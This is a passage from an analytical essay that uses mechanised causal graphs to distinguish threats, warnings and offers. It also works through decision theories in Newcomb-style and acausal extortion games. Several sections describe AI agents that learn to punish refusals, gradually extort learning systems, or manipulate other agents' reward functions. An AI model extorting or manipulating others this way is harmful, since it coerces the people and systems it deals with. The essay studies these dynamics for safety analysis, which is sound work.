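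One solution is to turn the response into a node, F, though this does not appear in the published work on causal games. The value of F is a function that gives the target's rule for each rule the threatener might adopt. If the target pays whenever refusing would leave it worse off, F assigns "pay" to "harm only if refused" and "refuse" to the threatener's other three pure rules. If the target never pays, F assigns "refuse" to all four.

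The mechanism edges are then as follows:

- Ũ₂ → F, because the target's payoffs affect how it responds;
- F → B̃ and Ã → B̃, because the target's rule is the result of applying F to the threatener's rule;
- Ũ₁ → Ã and F → Ã, because the threatener chooses the rule that brings it the most once the target has responded.

The graph has no cycle, and it now represents the threatener's reason for committing. The value of F also specifies what the target does when it is indifferent.

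All three approaches predict successful extortion in the original demand game. They differ when the target refuses every demand on principle, its payoffs are unchanged, and the threatener has a chance to learn this before choosing its rule.

| Situation | Added decision to commit | Anticipating relation | Response node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demand game | (3, −3) | (3, −3) | (3, −3) |
| Harm costs the target 2 instead of 5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
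| Target refuses every demand on principle | (0, 0) | (−1, −5) | (0, 0) |

With the added decision, the threatener knows the target's list of reactions and sees that no commitment will work, and with the response node it learns this from F. The anticipating relation, however, has no arrow from B̃ or from any other sign of the target's principles, so the threatener makes the commitment and ends up carrying out the harm. The modeller could correct this by rewriting the threatener's relation, but would have to do so separately for every kind of target.

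The response node can also represent a threatener who misjudges the target. If the modeller leaves F unchanged and fixes the target's rule directly at "refuse", the threatener still expects the target to pay and commits to "harm only if refused". The payoffs are then (−1, −5).

The published idea closest to F may be in settable systems, an earlier type of causal model that Hammond and colleagues compare with their own. Settable systems split a variable into a "response", the value that its causes produce, and a "setting", the value that other variables receive. This separates how something would respond from what it is made to do, but it does not put the whole pattern of responses into one node. Garrido-Merchán explains a related idea in machine learning called opponent shaping, in which a learning agent gets credit for changing what another agent learns.

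Adding F requires a third layer, because every mechanism in a mechanised graph belongs to one object-level variable, whereas F is the mechanism of another mechanism. The existing graphical tests and theorems do not cover graphs with three layers. F would also be hard to measure, because an experimenter would have to impose many different rules on the threatener and record how the target adapts to each.

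The target may itself choose F. A target known for never paying gets 0 in the demand game, while one who pays whenever refusing would be worse gets −3, so the target has a reason to build a reputation for refusing. To represent that choice, the modeller would need another node for how the threatener responds to different values of F. The threatener might then try to influence that node, and the modeller has to decide at which layer to stop.

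## Testing whether influence was the reason for acting

The graph has the same arrow from Ã to B̃ whether the threatener has a violent temper or has committed itself to "harm only if refused" in order to be paid. To tell the two apart, we need a definition of acting for the sake of an outcome and a way to apply it to another agent's rule.

### Defining intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if the money were coming to him anyway. He foresaw the loss of the car, but it was a side effect, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other choice would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed.

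The formal definition builds on work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They assume an agent that maximises its expected payoff according to its own beliefs. The modeller compares its action, *a*, with a reference set of other actions. The agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing *a* if some set O′, which contains O, meets two conditions:

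1. For at least one action *a′* in the reference set, EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with O′ as under *a*). In words, *a′* would be at least as good as *a* if the variables in O′ were sure to take the values that *a* would give them.
2. No smaller set drawn from O′ meets the first condition.

The definition allows for a larger set because an agent can have several reasons. In one example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. If one death were guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other person. Only a guarantee of both deaths removes his reason, so he intends both. The second condition excludes side effects. Without it, Bob would count as intending to destroy the car, because guaranteeing both the money and the car's destruction would also stop him lighting the fire.

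Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a step to identify which outcome an agent intends. The intended outcome must be a possible result of the action, and no other possible result can be better for the agent. A surgeon whose patient dies in surgery intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

Ward and colleagues object to this step. Suppose a recommender system earns a reward when a viewer keeps watching, and a larger one when the viewer falls asleep with the app running. The system cannot make anyone fall asleep, but because that is the best possible result, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the system intends the viewer to watch only when the viewer is asleep.

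Ward and colleagues' own definition of intention applies to a policy and to particular settings, where a setting is one way that all the chance events could turn out. It guarantees an outcome only in chosen settings, and both the set of variables and the sets of settings must be as small as possible. Under this definition, the recommender intends only the viewing that it brings about. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph has a directed path from its decision, through that outcome, to its payoff. Carey and colleagues looked for the same path when they analysed recommenders.

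### The target's decision and the target's rule

Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to models with a single decision. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that their framework extends to several agents and to strategies, but they do not work out such a case. Treating the target's decision rule as an outcome that the threatener might intend therefore extends both papers.

Suppose the target in the demand game has refused and the threatener harms it. The graph has no path from A to B, so the threatener cannot have intended to affect the refusal. The payoffs support the same conclusion, because harming brings −1 and doing nothing brings 0. Doing nothing was therefore already better, even without guaranteeing any outcome, so the smallest set that meets the first condition is the empty set, and the harm served no purpose within the game.

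Now suppose the threatener chooses a rule and the target responds to it. "Harm only if refused" gives the threatener a utility of 3, while "never harm" gives 0 because the target then refuses. If the target's rule were fixed at "pay", "never harm" would also give 3. The first condition therefore holds if we guarantee the target's rule but not otherwise, so the threatener intended to affect that rule. The influence runs along the path Ã → B̃ → B → U₁, which exists only in the mechanised graph.

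A single act can have the same purpose if the game continues. Suppose the target refuses to pay in the first of two rounds. Punishing the target lowers the threatener's payoff by 1 and cannot undo the refusal. But if the target learns from the punishment and pays in the second round, the threatener gains 3.

| After a refusal, the threatener | Target's next rule can respond | Next rule fixed at "pay" | Next rule fixed at "refuse" |
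|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes | −1 + 3 = 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Punishing is the better choice only in the first column, where it can change the target's rule. If the target were going to pay in the next round anyway, the threatener would do better not to punish. It therefore intends to affect the target's rule in the next round, not the refusal it is punishing. A test applied only to the refusal would not detect this intention.

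If the punishment changes the target's rule with probability *p*, it is worthwhile when 3*p* is greater than 1. If the change would last ten rounds, *p* only needs to exceed 1/30.

The example assumes a target that learns from experience. A target that reasoned ahead would see that the threatener gains nothing by punishing a refusal in the last round, and would refuse. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, explains how punishment in stages can work on people too. A loan shark who cuts off one finger gains nothing from that finger, but the debtor now expects to lose more fingers and therefore pays.

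The threatener doesn't have to announce the threat. Paul Christiano's post *implicit extortion* describes a manipulator who harms a learning system whenever it fails to do what the manipulator wants, until the system learns to comply. In his example, the manipulator asks for $100 ten times. The system has learned to pay but still tries refusing one time in ten. Punishing that refusal costs the manipulator $500 and the system $150. Paying $100 is better for the system than losing $150, and the manipulator makes $900 − $500 = $400. In the demand game, if the target experiments by refusing a fraction ε of the time, the threatener gets 3(1 − ε) − ε = 3 − 4ε per round, which is positive when ε is below 3/4.

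Punishment is more expensive for the manipulator early on, when the system rarely pays. Christiano suggests that the manipulator could begin by paying $20 for every $10 it receives, then gradually replace the reward with punishment. A learner that compares only the results of paying and refusing cannot tell reward from punishment. *mechanism design for ai* discusses a planner that uses the same method to teach learning agents to cooperate, and points out that agents who can be taught this way can also be taught to hand over protection money.

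An agent can also change another agent's decision rule by changing what that agent wants. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* considers artificial assistants that learn their goals from people, and argues that agents may have an incentive to manipulate each other's reward functions to change each other's policies. In the graph, this influence reaches the target's decision rule through Ũ₂, and the same definition of intention applies.

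### Why intention does not pick out threats

Suppose we change one number in the demand game so that the threatener gains 1 by harming a target who has refused. This threatener, the one with the violent temper, would harm a refuser with or without an audience, so telling the target about its rule is a warning in Schelling's sense.

The definitions still imply that the agent intends the target to pay. "Harm only if refused" brings the agent 3, and "never harm" brings it 0 because the target would refuse. With the target's rule fixed at "pay", "never harm" also brings 3, so the first condition holds. This is reasonable, since someone who gives a warning may very much want the other person to heed it. So an intention to influence the target is not enough to establish a threat, and we also need to know whether the agent would have adopted its rule if influence had been impossible.

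### Rival marks of a threat

Elhauge, a legal scholar, asks that question about contracts to explain why courts sometimes refuse to enforce an agreement because one side obtained it by threatening a lawful act. He calls a threat contrived if the threatened act would not have occurred had no threat been possible. If the act would have occurred anyway, he calls the message an uncontrived warning. The criterion does not depend on the speaker's purpose, although the lack of any other reason for the act is good evidence that a threat is contrived.

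In *Is that a threat?*, a study of threats as a kind of speech, Schiller describes a group of friends voting on which film to watch. One of them loses the vote and says he is going home. This is a threat if he would stay for the film he prefers, but an announcement if he has just remembered that he left the oven on and would leave whatever the others chose. On Schiller's account, someone making a threat is trying to get the listener to accept that they are now playing a different game, whereas someone giving a warning is providing information about the game already under way.

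A second approach, proposed in the discussion beneath Christiano's post, distinguishes extortion from trade by the target's interests. You are worse off if others expect you to give in to extortion, but better off if they expect you to pay in a trade. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes a similar point about signals: giving in to extortion encourages more extortion, while completing a bargain encourages more trade.

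Another definition of extortion compares payoffs with a default, the outcome if nobody makes a demand. Surrender must be the extorter's best result and worse than the default for the victim, and carrying out the threatened harm must leave both worse off than the default. If the default is (0, 0), the demand game meets these conditions, with payoffs of (3, −3) for surrender and (−1, −5) for the harm. The case of the violent threatener does not meet them, because the threatener gains from the harm.

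Philosophers have long considered how to choose the default. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains, Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion compares a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A threat makes some choice worse for the recipient than this default, while an offer does not. Nozick also required that the coercer be trying to keep the other person from doing something.

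*Coercive Offers* reports a version by Hillel Steiner that compares, from the recipient's point of view, accepting (*a*), declining (*b*) and what happens without a proposal (*n*). An offer has *a* > *b* = *n*, and a threat has *n* > *a* > *b*. A "throffer", which combines the two, has *a* > *n* > *b*. The paper objects that an offer can be unattractive, in which case *b* is greater than *a*. For the target in the demand game, *n* is 0, *a* is −3 and *b* is −5, so the proposal is a threat.

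### Two tests and three games

Elhauge's criterion and the one from Christiano's discussion can both be expressed as interventions on a mechanised graph. The resulting two tests go beyond both original proposals.

**Test 1: is the agent's rule still optimal when the target's rule cannot respond?** The modeller fixes the target's rule at "refuse" and checks whether the agent's rule is optimal, then repeats the check with the target's rule fixed at "pay". The agent's rule passes if it is optimal both times. Each intervention removes the arrow from Ã to B̃, so a rule that passes does not depend on influencing the target.

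**Test 2** is whether the target gains by being known not to respond. The modeller compares the target's payoff when it responds to the agent's rule with its payoff when the agent can adapt, knowing beforehand that the target will refuse whatever happens.

The table shows the results of both tests for a threat, a warning and an offer. The threat is the demand game, and the warning is the version of that game with the violent threatener. In the offer, the agent is a seller who can deliver goods after seeing whether the target has paid. The goods cost the seller 1 and are worth 5 to the target, and the price is 3.

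| | Threat | Warning | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's possible act | Harm | Harm | Delivery |
| Target refuses, agent does not act | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Target refuses, agent acts | (−1, −5) | (1, −5) | (−1, 5) |
| Target pays, agent does not act | (3, −3) | (3, −3) | (3, −3) |
| Target pays, agent acts | (2, −8) | (2, −8) | (2, 2) |
| The agent's rule | Harm only if refused | Harm only if refused | Deliver only if paid |
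| Result when the target responds | (3, −3) | (3, −3) | (2, 2) |
| Target fixed at "refuse": agent's payoff (best available) | −1 (0) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Target fixed at "pay": agent's payoff (best available) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 2 (3) |
| **Test 1** | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Target's payoff if known to refuse | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| **Test 2** | Gains 3 | Loses 2 | Loses 2 |

The warning passes test 1 because the agent would follow its rule whatever the target did. The threat and the offer both fail because each commits the agent to something it would rather not do. The threatener must harm a target who refuses, and the seller must deliver to a target who has already paid. Test 2 distinguishes the threat from the offer, because being known for refusing spares a target the threat but leaves a customer without the goods.

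Elhauge's criterion corresponds to the first half of test 1, because he asks only about the threatened act. That half alone would group the offer with the warning, since the seller would keep the goods from a non-payer anyway. The second half identifies the offer as another attempt at influence.

Test 2 and Elhauge's criterion also give different answers for a throffer. Suppose the threatener rewards a target who pays, so that paying leaves the target with 1 instead of −3, while refusal still brings harm. The threat to harm is contrived. But the proposal looks like an offer under Test 2, because a target known for refusing would get 0 instead of 1 and so loses by not responding.

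The tests apply only to agents. An earthquake would pass test 1, since it does not respond to anyone's rule, but it has no rule of its own to choose. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) makes this distinction explicitly in its instructions for a language model that detects threats. The instructions describe a coercive threat as one agent intimidating another to gain something, and exclude natural hazards.

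### Penalties an agent sets for itself

In these games, a rule passes test 1 exactly when the agent would carry it out without a commitment. This is a problem because a threatener that has arranged to lose 2 units if it fails to punish a refusal also passes, so its threat counts as a warning under the test.

Elhauge makes this objection to Schelling's own distinction, which depends on what the threatener would want to do just before making the threat. By then, the threatener may already have arranged the penalty. Elhauge instead asks what would have happened if no threat had ever been possible. In that case, nobody would have arranged such a penalty.

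The remedy is to treat the penalty as part of the rule. With the target fixed at "refuse", arranging the penalty and then doing harm brings −1, while doing neither brings 0, so the combined rule correctly fails test 1. The modeller therefore has to begin the analysis before the agent starts preparing its threat. Elhauge's examples of such preparation include working oneself into a rage and taking on debt so that less money is left to pay damages for breaking a contract.

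### Ties

When the target is certain to pay, "harm only if refused" and "never harm" both give the threatener a payoff of 3. A tie is enough under the definitions of intention, which require only that the alternative be at least as good. Intention is harder for an experimenter to detect from behaviour, because an indifferent agent may carry on as before.

This matters for a second definition from Ward and colleagues, designed for systems whose beliefs and goals nobody can inspect. On this behavioural definition, a system intends an outcome if its policy changes when someone guarantees that outcome. The set of outcomes must again be as small as possible. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent behaves optimally under every intervention and prefers its policy to an alternative only when that policy gains it strictly more. A threatener that keeps "harm only if refused" out of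 inertia breaks the second assumption. The behavioural test would find no intention, although the threatener adopted its rule only to get paid.

Occasional mistakes by the target break the tie. Suppose the target's rule is to pay, but it fails to do so one time in ten. "Never harm" then earns the agent 2.7 on average in both the threat and the warning. "Harm only if refused" earns 2.6 in the threat, where the agent loses 1 by punishing a mistake, and 2.8 in the warning, where it gains 1. If the target paid at this rate whatever the agent's rule, the calculating threatener would drop its rule and the violent one would keep it. A small fee for maintaining a commitment would also reveal the calculating threatener by making it drop its rule, but the violent one might drop its rule too if the fee exceeded what it expected to gain from harming.

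Guaranteeing an outcome can be difficult in practice. Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural definition on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by instructing it to make a user say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, and did not stop when the user said "apple". These results fit the definition well.

Another trial gave a less clear result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the change implies that the model had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have helped the model recognise what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A similar problem can arise when an experimenter tells a threatening agent that its target will pay regardless, because the message may also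 suggest that the target is weak or that someone is watching.

### Mixed motives

Many threateners partly enjoy the harm. Let *h* be the threatener's payoff from harming a target who has refused, which is −1 in the threat and 1 in the warning. The result of test 1 changes at *h* = 0, so threateners with *h* = −0.1 and *h* = −1 both fail, although the first needs much less persuading to carry out the harm.

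A graded measure is more informative. If the target pays with probability *q* after the threatener commits, the threatener's expected payoff is 3*q* + (1 − *q*)*h*. Committing is worthwhile if *q* is greater than −*h*/(3 − *h*), which is 1/4 when *h* is −1 and about 0.03 when *h* is −0.1. The lower this threshold, the less the threatener relies on influencing the target. When *h* is 0, the threshold is zero and influence is no longer needed to explain the rule.

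The violent threatener has two reasons for its rule, the payment and the harm itself. With the same one-in-ten mistakes, guaranteeing the payment alone does not make "never harm" as good as its rule, because "never harm" brings 2.7 and the rule brings 2.8. Guaranteeing both the payment and the occasional harm does make "never harm" as good. The violent threatener therefore intends both, like Louis with his two victims. This is consistent with its passing test 1, because an agent can intend an effect and still have enough reason to act without it.

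A more serious complication is that a threatener may harm a target to influence whoever sees it. Suppose it harms a target who would never pay, and a second target sees this and pays 3. The threatener loses 1 by carrying out the harm, so its total is 2, and harming the first target is optimal even with that target's rule fixed at "refuse". Test 1 would wrongly classify the harm as a warning. The modeller has to fix the rule of everyone who might learn of the harm, including the same target in later rounds. If the second target is also fixed at "refuse", harming yields −1 and doing nothing yields 0, so the threatener's rule fails the test.

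The reference set in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition also affects how we describe mixed motives. In one of their examples, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job with the same pay. Similarly, a gang member who uses threats to demand money intends to be paid if the alternative is making no threat. If the only alternative is a different threat that would bring in the same money, the payment no longer explains his choice.

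### Disputed baselines

Nozick's best-known example concerns a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to be treated. Nozick proposed that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

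The two tests classify the owner's proposal as an offer. The owner would beat the slave after a refusal in any case, and would spare him only to get the task done. If the slave were known for refusing, the owner would beat him as usual. Both tests use a predictive baseline, and the graph does not represent what the owner is entitled to do.

Elhauge defends a predictive baseline for contract law. If someone will commit a wrongful act anyway, banning warnings about it ensures that the act takes place, when an agreement could have left both sides better off. This argument is about which agreements courts should enforce, so it is no reason to regard the slave owner's proposal as innocent.

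Some disputes about baselines are about where the graph begins. The encyclopedia describes an example from David Zimmerman, in which an employer prevents anyone on an island from building a boat, then offers a destitute worker there a job for very low pay. If the graph starts with the job offer, the worker gains by accepting and would lose if the employer knew the worker would refuse. If it starts earlier, the employer's rule is to block the boats and then offer the job. An employer who knew that the worker would never accept would have no reason to block the boats, and the worker could leave. The worker now gains if the employer knows the worker would refuse, so the scheme as a whole counts as a threat.

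Hard bargaining is another difficult case. According to *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's baseline by pointing out that a merchant who raises prices makes customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. Suppose the seller in the offer game insists on 4 instead of 3. The customer gets 1 by paying 4 and 0 by not buying, so a customer known never to buy is worse off. But if the seller knows that the customer will pay 3 and no more, the seller does better to sell at 3 than to lose the sale, and the customer gets 2. On test 2, the sale itself is an offer, but the demand for the extra unit resembles a threat.

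Contract law contains a similar distinction. Elhauge discusses a supplier that had agreed to provide metal castings for 50 cents each. The price of metal rises, rivals charge 55 cents but would take months to deliver, and the supplier refuses to supply the castings for less than 75 cents. He argues that a refusal to supply below 55 cents could be a genuine warning, because the supplier might prefer not to supply at the old price. The insistence on 75 is contrived, because the supplier would have accepted less. A model in which the buyer can only pay 75 or refuse cannot show this, so the modeller needs to include the intermediate prices.

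Finally, a threat in this sense may be legitimate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a law punishing people who fail to help in an emergency is technically extortion if an egoist would walk past by default. Most people benefit from living under such a law, so they accept it. The tests identify how an agent is trying to exert influence, but not whether it has a right to do so.

### Habits that nobody chose

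Elhauge describes a loan shark who has developed a disposition to punish debtors severely. He would kill a debtor for refusing to pay, even if he hid the killing so well that it could not affect his reputation. At that moment he passes test 1, because the killing does not depend on influencing anyone. But he may have developed this disposition because it frightens debtors into paying.

The same can happen without any choice. Suppose some individuals in a population inherit the habit "harm only if refused" and others inherit "never harm". Targets can recognise which habit each individual has, and individuals who do better have more offspring. Those with the first habit get 3 per encounter and those with the second get 0, so the first habit spreads. If targets had always refused, individuals with the first habit would have got −1, which is worse than 0, and the habit would have died out. The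 habit therefore exists because of its influence on targets, even though no individual needs to have weighed the consequences.

For such cases, the modeller can apply test 1 to the process that produced the habit, by fixing the targets' rules for the whole period in which the habit developed. A threatening habit passes if it would have spread anyway, perhaps because aggression was useful against predators, and fails if it spread because targets gave in. This follows Kenton and colleagues, who argue that a thermostat does not adapt by itself but is part of an adaptive system that includes its designers.

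Trained systems raise the same issue. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper considers systems that learn by trial and error without a model of what their actions cause. It suggests that a reward could stand in for wanting and that training makes the rewarded act more likely, but concedes that this may stretch the idea of belief too far.

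*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead assesses intention at the level of design, counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason an algorithm has its structure. Neither approach needs the trained system to reconsider its rule on each occasion. But training can produce a habit because of the habit's influence on targets, even though nobody designed it for that purpose. For example, an engineer who rewards a system for the money it collects may not foresee that it will learn to punish refusals.

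Whether a system learns to threaten depends on how far ahead training assigns credit, since punishing a refusal benefits the system only if later rounds count. A target that adapts slowly makes threatening harder to learn, because the payment may come long after the punishment that led to it.

Test 2 also depends on the time scale. A target that becomes known for refusing gains 3 if the threatener can adapt at once. If the threatener acts from a fixed habit, the target suffers the harm and gets −5, which is worse than paying. Refusing becomes worthwhile only when training or selection has had time to weaken the habit. A target that meets the threatener once therefore has the same reason to pay as after a genuine warning, and its refusal benefits later targets.

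## Agents who predict each other without contact

In the cases so far, the target learned the threatener's rule from a letter, a reputation or a visible commitment. Some proposed threats and trades involve no message. Each party predicts how the other would behave, for example by studying a copy of its source code, and acts on that prediction. Writers on the subject call such dealings acausal because neither party's act has an ordinary causal effect on the other party.

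In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use mechanised graphs to describe agents who predict each other without contact. They take their cases from decision theory, the study of how an agent should rank its options. They expect such cases to matter more for AI systems than for people, because people rarely meet exact copies of themselves, while anyone who holds an AI system's code can copy or inspect it.

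### Predicting a rule instead of an act

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-box") or only the opaque one ("one-box"). A predictor that has been right in 99% of past cases has already put $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. The contents can no longer change, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000. Yet agents who one-box almost always get $1 million, while those who two-box almost always get only $1,000.

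The object-level graph has a decision D, a prediction P and a payoff U. It has no arrow from D to P, because the prediction came first, and none from P to D, because the agent doesn't see the prediction. A modeller can explain why D and P still match by adding a common cause, such as a predisposition to take one box. MacDermott and colleagues instead explain the match through the mechanisms. The agent's decision rule D̃ determines D, and an arrow from D̃ to P̃ represents the predictor's knowledge of the agent.

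In the transparent version of the problem, the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing, which adds an arrow from P to D. If the prediction also depended on the decision, the object-level graph would contain a cycle, and the accurate predictor that the story assumes might be impossible. For example, a contrary agent takes both boxes if it sees the million and one box if it doesn't. A predictor who fills the box for one-boxers and leaves it empty for two-boxers will be wrong about this agent every time. Christopher Meacham avoided this difficulty by stipulating that agents may not follow such rules.

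MacDermott and colleagues change the problem so that the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing the million. The predictor fills the second box if and only if the agent would then take only that box. The contrary agent would take both, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box, which does not falsify the prediction, because the prediction was about what it would do on seeing the million. The arrows now run from D̃ to P̃, then to P and D, and form no cycle.

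They generalize this to the principle that an accurate prediction depends on the agent's decision rule rather than its decision. The demand game is already an example, because the target needs to predict what the threatener would do after a refusal, even if the target never refuses.

### Six ways to evaluate a choice

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by how they calculate expected utility. An "updateful" theory evaluates a decision given what the agent has observed (O), while an "updateless" theory evaluates a whole decision rule and ignores the observation. Within each group, the agent can condition on its choice, as if learning a fact about itself, or intervene on it in either of two kinds of causal model.

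| | Evidential: conditioning | Causal: physical intervention | Functional: logical intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | E[U ∣ D = d, O = o] | E[U ∣ do(D = d), O = o] | E[U ∣ do(D = d), O = o] |
| Updateless | E[U ∣ D̃ = d̃] | E[U ∣ do(D̃ = d̃)] | E[U ∣ do(D̃ = d̃)] |

The causal and functional formulas look identical, but they apply to different graphs. By convention, "evidential decision theory" (EDT) and "causal decision theory" (CDT) refer to the updateful versions, and "functional decision theory" (FDT) refers to the updateless one.

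In Newcomb's problem, an agent who conditions on one-boxing expects 99% of $1 million, or $990,000. An agent who conditions on two-boxing expects 1% of $1 million plus $1,000, or $11,000. The expectations differ because the decision is evidence about the agent's decision rule, and therefore about the prediction. A physical intervention on the decision D cuts the arrow from the rule D̃ to D, so the chance of finding the million is the same for both acts and two-boxing is better by $1,000. A physical intervention on D̃ leaves the arrow from D̃ to P̃ in place, so one-boxing is again the better choice.

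In the transparent version, an agent who can see the million gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, and all three updateful formulas recommend this. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent averages $11,000. An agent who would take one box on seeing the million, and both otherwise, averages $990,010. Either type of agent would therefore make a binding commitment to one-box if it could do so before the prediction. An updateless agent behaves as though it had made that commitment.

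The table also includes the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an opponent with identical source code. Each can cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
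| Updateful FDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

### Physical and logical causation

Updateless CDT and FDT differ in the last column because of what it means to intervene on a rule. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the twin cooperates with probability *p*, and *p* stays the same whatever the agent does, the agent's expected payoff is 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting. If the twin is sure to do the same as the agent, the agent gets 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

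Under physical causation, intervening on the agent's rule means altering the compiled program on one machine. The twin runs on another machine, so its rule stays the same. The shared source code is a common cause of both rules, and no arrow connects them directly. Under logical causation, the intervention changes what the source code compiles to wherever it runs, so the graph has an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's. Choosing a whole rule is not enough to bring about cooperation, because neither player observes anything before choosing and the physical graph has no arrow between the rules.

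These calculations need different kinds of evidence. For an evidential calculation, the agent can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they chose and received. For a causal one, an experimenter can randomly assign acts or rules to similar agents, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignment. MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could find out what one of FDT's logical interventions would do. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only correlations and seems to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined.

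A deterministic program has only one output, so supposing that it had another contradicts a mathematical fact. Soares and Fallenstein describe an attempt to get around this with formal proofs. The agent considers the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some output of its algorithm would lead to each one. Suppose the options are High, Medium and Low, from most to least valuable, and the program being evaluated always outputs Low. The agent can prove that the program does not output Medium. Since anything follows from a contradiction, it can also prove that outputting Medium would lead to the best outcome, so the method may recommend Medium. Drawing a graph is no easier, because the modeller would have to recognise the same algorithm written in another programming language, or in an opponent that copies the agent only 80% of the time.

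Two papers from 2026 try to settle Newcomb's problem without logical causation. The first, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), draws an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction and asks which theory a policymaker should teach a whole population. The answer depends on how much the probability of a two-boxing prediction would rise if everyone switched from EDT to CDT. CDT does better if the rise is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.1 percentage points for prizes of $1,000 and $1 million. A predictor who relies only on age or schooling would not notice the switch, but one who reads brain activity might. The dispute therefore depends on a physical quantity that an experiment could measure, though the analysis does not cover a twin on another machine.

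*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues that in Newcomb's problem, an ordinary predictor, who exploits statistical patterns, gives the agent no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. A nearly perfect predictor, however, would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. The agent could not tell whether it was the simulation, and if it was, choosing one box would cause the predictor to fill that box. Even causal decision theory (CDT) would then recommend one-boxing. The same argument would give the target of a threat an ordinary causal reason to refuse if it might be the threatener's simulation and cared what happened to the real target. The argument does not apply when the threatener predicts by proof or from statistics.

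Other formal work assumes one view. *On multiagent online problems with predictions* (2025) studies competing agents who receive forecasts. It notes that its results implicitly use causal decision theory (CDT) and leaves the interaction between prediction and choice for later work.

### The demand game without contact

Suppose the threatener and the target each obtained a copy of the other's source code long ago. Neither sends a message about its decision rule, and the threatener learns only at the end whether the target has paid. MacDermott and colleagues' formulas apply directly to this case, though their paper does not discuss extortion.

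We start from the threatener's view and assume that the target predicts the threatener's rule correctly and pays only if refusing would be worse. Under all three updateful formulas, a threatener who has seen a refusal does better by doing nothing, so the target refuses, as in the subgame perfect equilibrium.

An updateless threatener compares whole rules. If it conditions on having the rule "harm only if refused", it expects the target to have foreseen the rule and paid, for a payoff of 3. "Never harm" has a payoff of 0. A logical intervention gives the same result, because it also changes the copy that the target studied. A physical intervention changes only the threatener's present rule, not the earlier copy. In that case, "harm only if refused" does no better than "never harm", whatever the target concluded from the copy, and it does worse if the target refuses.

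If the threatener correctly predicts the target's rule and adopts "harm only if refused" only against a target who will pay, then a target that uses conditioning or a logical intervention expects 0 from refusing and −3 from paying. A target that uses a physical intervention holds the threatener's rule fixed. If it thinks that this rule is "harm only if refused" with probability *t*, and "never harm" otherwise, it refuses only if *t* is below 3/5, the same threshold as for a probabilistic threat. The target observes nothing before it chooses, so the updateful and updateless versions give the same result.

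| | Does the threatener have a reason to threaten? | Does the target have a reason to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | No | Yes |
| CDT | No | Only if a threat is unlikely enough |
| Updateful FDT | No | Yes |
| Updateless EDT | Yes | Yes |
| Updateless CDT | No | Only if a threat is unlikely enough |
| FDT | Yes | Yes |

If each agent could inspect the other's current rule instead of an old copy, both answers for updateless CDT would become "yes", because the physical graph would contain the necessary arrow.

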